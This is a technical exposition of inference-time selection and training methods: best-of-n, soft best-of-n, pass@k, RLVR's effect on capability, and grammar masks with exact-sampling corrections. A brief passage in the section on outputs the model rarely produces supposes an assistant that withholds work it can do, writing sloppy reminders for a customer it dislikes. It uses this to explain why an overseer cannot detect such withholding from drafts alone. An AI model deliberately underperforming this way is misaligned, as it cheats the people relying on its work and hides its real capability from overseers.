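Without ties, best-of-n is also exponential reweighting, with log u in place of the score, because it multiplies the probability of each draft by n × u^(n−1), which equals n × e^((n−1) log u). Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that best-of-n and exponential reweighting by the score agree exactly for a single output only if the score is log u, up to rescaling and adding a constant.

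How much best-of-n loses in other cases depends on what the owner values. If the owner values the win rate, the loss is tiny. Best-of-64 has a win rate of 98.4615 percent, and the highest possible at the same KL divergence is 98.4617 percent. The loss is also small for the curt, polite and warm notes, whose proportions come from an example by Beirami and colleagues. Best-of-4 has a win rate of 71.7 percent there, and the optimum at the same divergence is 72.4 percent. But the two distributions are quite different. The optimal one releases 41 percent warm notes and 4 percent curt ones, while best-of-4 releases 34 percent warm notes and 0.8 percent curt ones.

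The loss can be large if the owner cares about the size of the scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 percent and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 gets an average score of 0.28 at a divergence of 0.60 nats, while exponential reweighting gets 0.37 at the same divergence. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs, so much of its divergence comes from making the middle output more common, even though that output is hardly any better than the worst one.

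Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the win rate is usually the more meaningful measure. People typically compare outputs rather than give them numerical scores, so it is unclear whether a true score exists. They prove that a well-chosen n makes best-of-n essentially optimal for the win rate among all methods that can only draw samples and score them. Their argument for the win rate is convincing for matters of taste, such as the tone of a note, but less so when the scores measure a quantity, such as money saved.

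Mroueh shows how much the average score can rise at all. If the tails of the proposer's scores are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

gain in average score ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

and so, for best-of-n,

gain in average score ≤ σ × √(2 × (log n − (n − 1)/n))

For n = 64, the limit is 2.52σ, and the actual gain is about 2.34σ if the scores are exactly normal. Doubling the limit would take about 890,000 drafts. A cleverer algorithm can't exceed the limit, because the first inequality applies to every method, including training. The limit is higher if the proposer produces outstanding drafts more often, so that the scores have heavier tails. It then includes an additional term proportional to the KL divergence itself. For example, if the scores follow an exponential distribution, best-of-64 gains about 3.7 standard deviations.

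### Long outputs

For long outputs, best-of-n and exponential reweighting can become nearly the same even when the owner cares about the size of the scores. Yang and colleagues consider texts of m tokens, where the proposer draws each token independently from the same distribution and a text's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The number of drafts grows with length as n = e^(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per token. As m grows, the KL divergence between the two methods' output distributions, divided by m, goes to zero.

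In real language models, each token depends on earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to proposers with memory, where each token depends on a fixed number of those before it. The score must still be a sum of contributions from neighbouring stretches of text. This allows a penalty for repeated words but generally rules out a judgment of whether a whole letter is tactful.

Neither theorem is much help in determining how many drafts an overseer can practically use. At a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token text takes e^10 (about 22,000) drafts, and a 1,000-token text takes e^100. Even if the divergence per token converges to zero, the total divergence between the two distributions can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the length of the text.

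Mroueh offers a bound for finite n. If the scores lie between −M and M, and β is set so that exponential reweighting has a divergence of log n, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most

√(2π) × Mβ × (e^(2Mβ) − 1) / √n

But this doesn't show that they converge. Reweighting can't multiply any probability by more than e^(2Mβ), so a divergence of log n requires e^(2Mβ) to be at least n. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as √n.

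The numerical evidence is more encouraging. When Yang and colleagues generated random probabilities and scores for more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two methods was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. But random scores are a favourable case, because they rarely produce lopsided examples like the one Verdun and colleagues constructed.

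### Soft best-of-n

An overseer can also approach exponential reweighting directly. In *soft best-of-n*, which Verdun and colleagues introduced, the overseer draws n drafts and picks one at random, giving draft i the probability

e^(β r_i) / (e^(β r_1) + … + e^(β r_n))

where r_i is its score. If β is 0, every draft has the same chance and the result is the base distribution. As β grows, the choice approaches plain best-of-n. If β stays fixed and n grows, the released drafts approach the exponentially reweighted distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that the remaining KL divergence, measured from the reweighted distribution to that of soft best-of-n, is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. They also show that no better rate than 1/n is possible in general.

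In the example with three outputs, the reweighted distribution that scores 0.37 has a β of about 3.4, and about 70 drafts are enough to guarantee that soft best-of-n comes within 0.1 nats of it. Plain best-of-n with 70 drafts would score 0.80 on average, but its divergence would be 2.8 nats, compared with at most 0.6 for soft best-of-n. Soft best-of-n therefore reduces the divergence but not the number of drafts. It does this by sometimes releasing a draft that the overseer knows is worse than another.

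With a perfect judge, this makes sense only if the owner also wants outputs close to the proposer's usual ones, for example to keep the shop's letters varied. It makes more sense when the score may be faulty, because strong selection can then favour outputs that it overrates.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that, for any n, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base distribution is at most that of its target, the exponentially reweighted distribution with the same β. The owner can therefore cap this divergence by choosing β, and then draw as many drafts as the budget allows.

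That limit is hard to calculate, because it depends on all the drafts that the proposer might write. Phan and colleagues give another upper bound that needs only the selection probabilities λ_1 to λ_n of the drafts in hand:

D = log n + Σ λ_i log λ_i

If four drafts have selection probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then D is 0.45 nats. If all four were equally likely to be selected, D would be 0. The average of D over many batches is at least the true divergence of soft best-of-n, and it exceeds the divergence of the reweighted distribution by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggests that this excess is actually at most about 0.15 nats.

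An earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues required scores with a known range R, and it approached βR as n grew, regardless of which outputs scored well. The new bound needs no limit on the scores, and it is smaller when the high-scoring outputs are ones the proposer already writes often. Phan and colleagues checked this on a set of eight outputs, small enough to calculate the true divergence exactly. When they moved the high scores from common outputs to rare ones, the average of D followed the true divergence closely, while the older bound stayed the same.

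## Outputs the model rarely or never produces

Under any selection rule, an overseer that can only veto can release only what the proposer has written. An output may be missing from the drafts because the proposer gives it zero probability, because its probability is too low for it to be likely to appear in any practical number of draws, or because the proposer can write it but withholds it.

When an output has a probability of exactly zero, the cause is usually the software around the model. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, for example those that make up the last 5 percent of the probability. Any text that needs a dropped token then has probability zero, as does any text longer than the length limit. Vetoing other outputs will never produce such a text, but changing the settings may.

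Other outputs have a positive probability but are too unlikely to get in practice. Suppose the owner wants a note to quote a 20-digit account number that appears nowhere in the assistant's files. The assistant would have to guess the digits, with about one chance in 10^20 of being right.

A proposer may also do worse on one request than on another that needs the same skills, which suggests that it is withholding work it could do. For example, the shop's assistant might write careful payment reminders to most customers but sloppy ones to a customer whose business it objects to.

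An overseer can't tell from the drafts for a single request whether the proposer is withholding good work or is incapable of it. Good drafts are rare in both cases, and the number of draws needed to get one depends only on how rare they are.

### Counting attempts

If an output has probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when np equals ln 20, or about 3. So

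draws needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing the output ≈ 3/p

This is three times the average wait of 1/p. A note that turns up once in 1,000 drafts takes about 3,000 draws. One that turns up once in a billion takes three billion, which would cost three million euros at a tenth of a cent per draft.

An overseer cannot show by sampling that a model's probability of success is zero. If n draws contain no success, the probability could still be as high as about 3/n. After 256 failures, for example, the overseer can be 95 percent confident only that it is below 1.2 percent.

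Researchers measure what a model can do with repeated attempts by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers draw N attempts, where N is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt:

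1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. With one correct answer in ten attempts, for example, half of all sets of five contain it, so pass@5 is 50 percent.

Pass@k is the success rate of an overseer that has k attempts to choose from and a perfect yes-or-no judge. An overseer with a worse judge will do worse because it may not recognise a correct attempt. Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability if the test checks only the final answer. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of finding the right one within 8,192 attempts.

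### Better proposals with the same veto

If good drafts are too rare, the obvious remedy is to improve the proposer and keep the veto. Kim and colleagues did this with their GUARD method in the experiments with the word "amazing" and with happy endings. GUARD first uses prompting or training to bring the proposer closer to the conditioned distribution, then rejects any output that still breaks the rule.

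Changing the proposer can distort the result, because the new proposer may favour some acceptable texts over others. Let g be the original base distribution conditioned on acceptable texts, p′ the distribution of the new proposer, a′ its acceptance rate, and g′ the distribution of the texts released after the veto. The argument that showed conditioning to be the smallest change also works here, with p′ as the base distribution and g as the distribution confined to acceptable texts. It gives the identity

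KL(g ‖ p′) = KL(g ‖ g′) + log(1/a′)

KL(g ‖ g′) is the distortion that remains after the veto, and log(1/a′) is the logarithm of the average number of draws. Neither can be negative, so neither can exceed their sum, KL(g ‖ p′). If training reduces that sum to 2 nats, the overseer needs at most e² (about 7.4) draws on average, and the distortion is at most 2 nats.

The identity also shows why a high acceptance rate isn't enough. A proposer that always writes the same acceptable sentence needs only one draw, but its distortion is infinite if any other sentence was acceptable. Prompting caused a milder loss of variety. On a scale of average similarity between texts, where higher means less variety, texts from the prompted model scored 0.488, compared with 0.365 for texts from the original model that passed the filter and 0.372 for those from the trained model.

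Training reduced the average number of draws from 435 to 2.4 for texts containing "amazing" and from 200 to 3.3 for stories with a happy ending.

Training for the first result took 800,000 sampled texts. It saves about 433 draws per released text, so after about 1,850 released texts it has saved as many samples as it used, ignoring the compute needed to update the model. If all 800,000 texts had been drawn from the original model, only about 1,840 would have passed and been available to learn from. Kim and colleagues got better results by sampling from the model as it improved, because more and more of its texts passed, and by starting from the prompted model to avoid the slow early phase.

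The R-fold bound still applies to GUARD, but with p′ in place of p. The proposer now puts more probability on the outputs the overseer wants, and the veto is no more powerful than before.

### Training on the overseer's verdicts

Kim and colleagues knew the distribution they wanted. More often, developers have only the judge's verdicts and train the model on those.

In *rejection fine-tuning*, developers sample many outputs, discard those the judge rejects, and train the model to predict the rest token by token. If this worked perfectly, the model would produce the same distribution of outputs as resampling until the judge accepts one. It would need fewer samples, but it wouldn't produce any output that resampling couldn't.

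*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) also uses failed attempts. An automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In the simplest form of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 0.875, and each failure gets −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training.

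Neither method can reinforce a success that the model never samples. Fine-tuning would have no successful example to train on, and every GRPO group would contain only failures. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 99.2 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes training needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games in a puzzle world where, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. They varied how often the games showed this switch and then applied GRPO. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, the models learned it in none of 90 runs. GRPO even reduced the small probability they gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding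 the key.

The number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The number of attempts mattered less than how they were grouped. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did when they were in groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and to models of at most 85 million parameters.

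In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a certain kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. This happened because it had learned to make the switch with other obstacles. The limit on what training can reinforce therefore applies more to skills than to individual outputs. A model can learn to write a text it has never sampled if the skill that text requires has succeeded in other outputs.

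### What training gains and loses

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives models new abilities or only makes them use their existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many attempts. The researchers concluded that the base models could already produce all the trained models' reasoning paths, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

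Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model from an unusually long RLVR run, with its base model question by question, because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. They allowed each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. Both models solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions. Only the trained model solved another 48, and only the base model solved another 175.

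Training typically made the model more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model from an earlier version of ProRL solved 96 percent of the questions at the first attempt and the base model solved 12 percent, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting legs, the trained model solved 28 percent at the first attempt and the base model 4 percent, but after 1,024 attempts the trained model had solved 30 percent and the base model 40 percent. Some of the losses may be less serious than they look. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 28 of 30 problems within 8,192 attempts and the trained model solved 25, but with that many attempts a few of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses.

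Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, also found that most gains were in problems the base model could already solve. They looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model had solved them in 23.5 percent of single attempts, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. In another model, much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the format the grader expected. But when they trained that model for 2,000 more steps, its accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so longer training did improve its reasoning.

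Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their base models under fixed token limits. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 percent of the change in scores came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. Yang also measured *reach*, which counts the trained model's successes on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong, then subtracts the reverse. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. This test is lenient, because eight failures are compatible with a success probability as high as 31 percent. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, only 3.5 percent of these apparent gains held up.

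### Why a better first attempt can cost later ones

Suppose that nine in ten mathematics problems can be solved only with algebra and one in ten only with a diagram, and that the right method always works. The base model uses algebra 60 percent of the time and diagrams 40 percent. Algebra earns more reward, so training shifts the shares to 90 and 10 percent. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 58 to 82 percent, but on the diagram problems it falls from 40 to 10 percent. With three attempts per problem, the trained model still solves slightly more problems than the base model (92.6 versus 92.1 percent), but with four the base model solves more (96.4 versus 93.4 percent).

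*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) generalises this example. In Liu's theory, a model has a fixed set of strategies that it uses across many problems, and training reweights them exponentially according to their average success. If every strategy can solve some problem that no other strategy can, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem, so avoiding all such losses would mean giving up the entire gain in pass@1. If, in addition, the base model's hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success, the base model's pass@k must overtake the trained model's at some k.

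If one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, training can favour it without doing worse on any problem. Even if each strategy is the best one for some problem, training can still replace them all with a single strategy that is nearly as good on every problem.

Liu trained no models but checked the theory against published results for Qwen2.5-7B. On the Omni-MATH benchmark, the trained model led the base model by 14.9 percentage points at one attempt and by 3.0 at 64, but trailed it by 0.8 at 256. On MATH500, the base model had not caught up by 256 attempts, which neither confirms nor refutes the theory, since it might catch up with more attempts.

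Liu's theory assumes that training only shifts probability between existing strategies, and can't add new ones or make any of them work better. The conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" follows directly from this assumption. The theory explains why losses accompany gains when the assumption holds, but we can't use it to determine whether training does anything else.

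Part of the loss may also come from training too long on problems the model can already sometimes solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem with a true success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already prefers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through them, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

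Chen and colleagues then gave the most weight to problems the model rarely solved and skipped those it solved in at least half of its attempts. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, pass@1 rose from 28.5 to 37.1 percent while pass@256 stayed at 78.5 percent. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. These results come from a single training run per method, and the base model could still overtake the trained one at a larger k. But they suggest that the loss in Liu's theory is often much smaller in practice than standard training makes it appear.

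### Evidence for new solutions

Chen and colleagues also argue that a fall in pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, can hide real gains. Before standard training, their model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 test problems. After training, it solved 38 of these but no longer solved 152 of the 711 it had solved before.

Some of the 38 gains are probably due to chance. A model that solves a problem 0.3 percent of the time has a 46 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 without any further training. The trained model solved 21 of the 38 problems only once in 256 attempts, and only 3 of them at least five times. Chance affects the losses too, but the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times. The evidence that training lost solutions is therefore stronger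 than the evidence that it found new ones.

In another experiment, they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a version of the algorithm that penalises failures even when the whole group fails. The model's pass@256 still rose above that of the base model on two benchmarks. Training made the sampled mistakes less likely, which moved probability to other answers, some of which were right. So a proposer can learn something from rejections alone. However, the model could probably already solve many of these problems given enough attempts, because a problem with a 90 percent chance of being solved in 256 attempts still has a 93 percent chance of going unsolved in eight.

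Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied a model that can search a small collection of texts. To answer a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", the model has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. More attempts don't solve this problem if each allows only one search. Zhai and colleagues therefore measured pass@(k, T), the chance of success in k attempts with up to T rounds of searching in each.

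On 100 questions of this kind, with five rounds per attempt, the base model was slightly ahead at the first attempt, by 36.3 to 33.5 percent. After 64 attempts, the trained model led by 81 to 77 percent. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, but it depends on very few questions. The trained model solved five that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of the six would be gains 11 percent of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted probability towards the strategies, among those the base model already used, that led to correct answers.

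| Comparison | Attempts per question | Success probability that zero successes can't rule out | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 1,024 to 16,384 | up to 0.3% to 0.02% | 48 | 175 |
| Chen and colleagues, standard training | 256 | up to 1.2% | 38 | 152 |
| Zhai and colleagues, two-step searches | 64 | up to 4.6% | 5 | 1 |

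The middle column uses 95 percent confidence. These comparisons show which solutions an overseer could get with a given number of attempts, which is usually what matters when the overseer can only veto. They cannot show that a solution was absent from the base model.

### New procedures from old parts

We can tell where a new solution comes from only if we know what the model could do before. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which they could check every step. Its rules allow the model to replace certain strings with a single letter, for example "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model first learned from long chains of single replacements. It then had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for a well-formed answer that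 ended in the right letter.

On the harder problems, a solution that makes one replacement at a time exceeds the limit, so the model has to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" with "a" directly. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although training had included only easier ones. It had found valid shortcuts on problems where it sometimes succeeded and then used them on problems where it had never succeeded.

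The base model still had to produce the parts. When the original training data contained single replacements but few chains of them, the model never reliably learned the shortcuts.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stopped improving. The judge checked only the format and the final letter, so some accepted solutions contained invalid steps, and fine-tuning trained the model to copy them. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so a bad step that is more common in the failures becomes less likely, even if it appears in some successes.

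The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fit within the length limit, but it rarely solved circuits with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts per circuit. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that it had never been shown or needed in training.

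This is good evidence that RLVR can build procedures that the base model practically never uses. But the base model failed the harder problems because of the length limit, and with more room it might have solved many of them one step at a time. By Yang's definitions, much of the improvement would then count as finishing in time rather than as reach, so the two findings are compatible. The distinction matters little to an overseer with a fixed length limit, because it can now get solutions that it couldn't get before.

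All of these experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle what longer training could add to much larger models.

### Help from outside, and keeping the old model

Developers can also give the proposer solutions that it didn't write. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. The new solutions can't be attributed to the veto alone, because the teacher supplied material that rejecting outputs could not have produced.

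Imitating outside solutions doesn't always help. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data in two ways, supervised fine-tuning solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while a form of RLVR solved fewer on four. On one of them, Minerva, RLVR led by 40.8 to 36.0 percent on the first attempt, but fine-tuning led by 66.9 to 55.1 percent after 256 attempts. In the search experiment of Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, a model that imitated expert searches answered three questions that the base model missed, but missed seven that the base model answered. It tried a median of 10 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 44 for the base model.

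An overseer can avoid some of the losses by keeping the base model. It can first try the trained model, which is more likely to succeed quickly, and turn to the base model if the first attempts fail. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the trained model solved 2,436 questions, the base model solved 2,563, and the two together solved 2,611.

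## Vetoing while the output is being written

So far, the overseer has waited for a finished output before judging it. This is wasteful for long outputs, because one bad step spoils the whole attempt. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, and each step is acceptable with probability 0.99, whatever came before it. A whole attempt is then acceptable with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. An overseer that judges only finished attempts needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it abandons each attempt at the first bad step, it still needs about 2.3 million steps. But if it vetoes each bad step and resamples only that step, it needs an average of 1/0.99 draws per step, or about 1,010 in total.

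This is consistent with the R-fold bound, which applies to each step separately. An overseer that makes 1.01 draws per step on average can make a step only about 1 percent more likely, but over 1,000 steps these factors multiply to about 23,000.

The saving depends on the overseer being able to judge each step on its own. If it can judge only blocks of 100 steps, 37 percent of blocks pass, and the task takes about 2,700 steps. Some errors are easy to catch in a single step, such as a wrong digit in an invoice sum. But whether an opening sentence is good often depends on how the proposer would continue.

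### How masks distort the output

The usual tool for vetoing single tokens is a *mask*, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. Developers use masks to make models write valid database queries or program code, where a formal grammar determines which texts are well formed. The mask permits a token if the text could still become well formed after it.

Masks change the relative odds of acceptable outputs, whereas whole-output resampling preserves them. Suppose the shop assistant's note has to fit into the 140 characters of a bank transfer. The proposer starts with a long greeting (opening A) 90 percent of the time, and only 1 percent of those drafts stay within the limit. It starts with "Invoice paid" (opening B) the other 10 percent of the time, and 90 percent of those drafts stay within the limit. Out of 1,000 drafts, 9 with opening A and 90 with opening B are short enough.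 Whole-output resampling conditions on the note being short enough, so about 9 percent of accepted notes start with A. A mask permits both openings, because both can still lead to a short note, so A keeps its share of 90 percent. The mask then forces the notes with opening A to end abruptly, in a way the proposer would rarely have chosen.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the proposer picks every digit with equal probability, conditioning gives each of the 17 permitted strings a probability of 1/17. With a mask, half of all outputs start with 0 and can then continue only with zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

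The mask goes wrong because it ignores how likely the proposer is to reach an acceptable ending after each token. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of a token v is

P(v | acceptable ending) = p(v) × h(v) / h

where h(v) is the chance of an acceptable ending if the proposer writes v and then continues without any veto, and h is the same chance before it writes v. For opening A, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or 9 percent.

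*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that a mask gives the correct probabilities at a step only if h(v) is the same for every permitted token. The 1,000-step task meets this condition because the chance of success depends only on how many steps remain, so resampling single steps causes no distortion there. The paper also proves that the KL divergence of the masked step from the correct one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h(v) to the smallest. In the bank transfer example, that ratio is 90, so the bound is 4.5 nats, and the actual divergence is 1.8 nats.

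To calculate h(v) exactly, the overseer would have to add up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations, and there are far too many of them. But it can measure the distortion of an output after the fact. Let Z be the total probability that the proposer gives to the permitted tokens at a step. The mask divides the probability of the chosen token by Z, so

masked probability of y = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)

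Conditioning divides p(y) by the acceptance rate, which is the same for every acceptable text. Multiplying each masked output's probability by the product of its Z values, and then rescaling, therefore restores the correct proportions. The product is 1/16 for 00000, because the mask removes half the probability at each of the last four digits, and 1 for the other 16 strings. This weighting lowers the probability of 00000 from 1/2 to 1/17.

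### Dead ends

A mask can also lead the proposer to a point from which it can't finish well. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* gives the example of a rule against words longer than five letters. After "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", no token has broken the rule, but the proposer must end the word there. Z is tiny at such a point, so a sudden fall in Z is a useful warning.

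The situation is worse if the check is too lenient and permits beginnings that have no acceptable ending. An overseer that can veto only the next token will then veto every option, however many times it resamples. The proposer may also never finish, for example if it keeps opening brackets, which the grammar always permits.

### Exact sampling and its cost

Whole-output resampling causes no distortion, so one remedy is to keep it but reduce the computation it takes. In *adaptive rejection sampling*, the software removes each rejected option from later draws. This is especially useful for single tokens. If the proposer gives a forbidden token a probability of 99 percent and there is only one alternative, plain resampling takes 100 draws on average, but the adaptive version takes at most two.

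*Fast Controlled Generation* uses adaptive rejection to avoid checking the whole vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. Its sampler typically checked two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.9 seconds for a full mask. But adaptive rejection gives each single token the same distribution as the mask does, so it saves time without removing the distortion.

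To reduce the distortion, they estimate Z from the tokens rejected at each step. They write several drafts in parallel, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights. With five drafts, the share of correct answers on a planning task rose from 18 to 53 percent, while the time per answer rose from 0.8 to 2.6 seconds. The correction made almost no difference on two tasks where the check permitted only beginnings that could still lead to a valid output. With a finite number of drafts, the method only approximates the conditioned distribution, which it approaches as the number grows.

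Adaptive rejection can also work on whole outputs, which makes it exact. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called CARS, which records every forbidden next token at every position a draft passed through, instead of only the one that made the draft fail. From these records, CARS calculates an upper limit on h for each beginning it has seen and uses these limits in place of h when it draws the next draft. If that draft breaks the rule in a way not yet recorded, CARS discards the whole draft and starts again, whereas a mask would replace the bad token and carry on. CARS removes only unacceptable texts and scales up the probabilities of all others by the same factor, so its accepted drafts follow the conditioned distribution exactly, starting with the first one.

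For the binary strings, a single draft of 00000 is enough. CARS records 01, 001, 0001 and 00001 as forbidden, which lowers the limit for strings starting with 0 from 1 to 1/16. The next draft starts with 0 with probability (1/2 × 1/16) / (17/32), which is exactly 1/17.

*Markov chain* methods start from a masked output and correct it afterwards. In the method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the software cuts the current output at some position, has the proposer write the rest again under the mask, and then either adopts the new version or keeps the old one. In the simplest variant, it replaces the whole output each time, and the probability of adopting the new one is

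min(1, weight of the new output / weight of the old output)

where the weight is the product of the Z values. In the binary example, the software always adopts a string starting with 1 in place of 00000, but makes the reverse change only one time in 16. The share of 00000 therefore falls from 50 percent to 27 percent after one step, 16 percent after two and 5.9 percent after ten, which is almost exactly 1/17.

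This variant also came closest to the conditioned distribution in the program synthesis experiments. After ten steps, its measured KL divergence was about a fifth of the mask's. The output is valid after every step, but each step requires generating another draft, and there is no general rule for when to stop.

Parys and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one, the model wrote chemical formulas for molecules of a given class, and in the other it wrote SQL database queries to answer questions.

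| Method | Drafts per 100 valid molecules | Drafts per SQL query | Correct SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 793 | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| Adaptive rejection | 220 | 1.39 | 57.4% |
| CARS | 183 | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Mask | 100 | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Markov chain, ten steps | 1,000 | 10.00 | 56.9% |

All the exact methods got about the same share of queries right, as expected, because they sample from the same distribution. The mask needed the fewest drafts, but its share of correct queries was about five percentage points lower, even though all its queries were well formed. CARS made up this difference with 11 percent more drafts. Its advantage was larger for XML files, where it needed 440 drafts to produce 100 valid ones, while neither plain nor adaptive rejection produced that many within 2,000 drafts.

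CARS helps much less when the forbidden texts share few beginnings. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failure rules out only texts with the same first 19 tokens. When Parys and colleagues asked for SQLite test files and included the grammar in the prompt, CARS failed to produce 100 valid files within 2,000 drafts for two Qwen models and Llama. A Markov chain is more practical in such cases because it always has a valid output to release.

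Users don't always need exactness, either. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used the generated SQLite files as starting points for automated software testing. Files from ten-step Markov chains led to tests that covered up to 33.7 percent of the program's branches, compared with 28.3 percent for masked files. But among the three variants of the method, the one furthest from the conditioned distribution had the highest coverage, though the differences between the variants were small.

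All of these methods need the proposer's token probabilities, so an overseer that sees only the text can't use them.

### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

An overseer that can't calculate h can try to predict it. In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues introduced SHIM, a correction that uses information already available in the mask's software. To apply a grammar, this software runs a parser, which tracks the structure of the text so far, and a lexer, which tracks the word in progress. In one of their grammars, for instance, only three operators are possible after the proposer writes "(bv".

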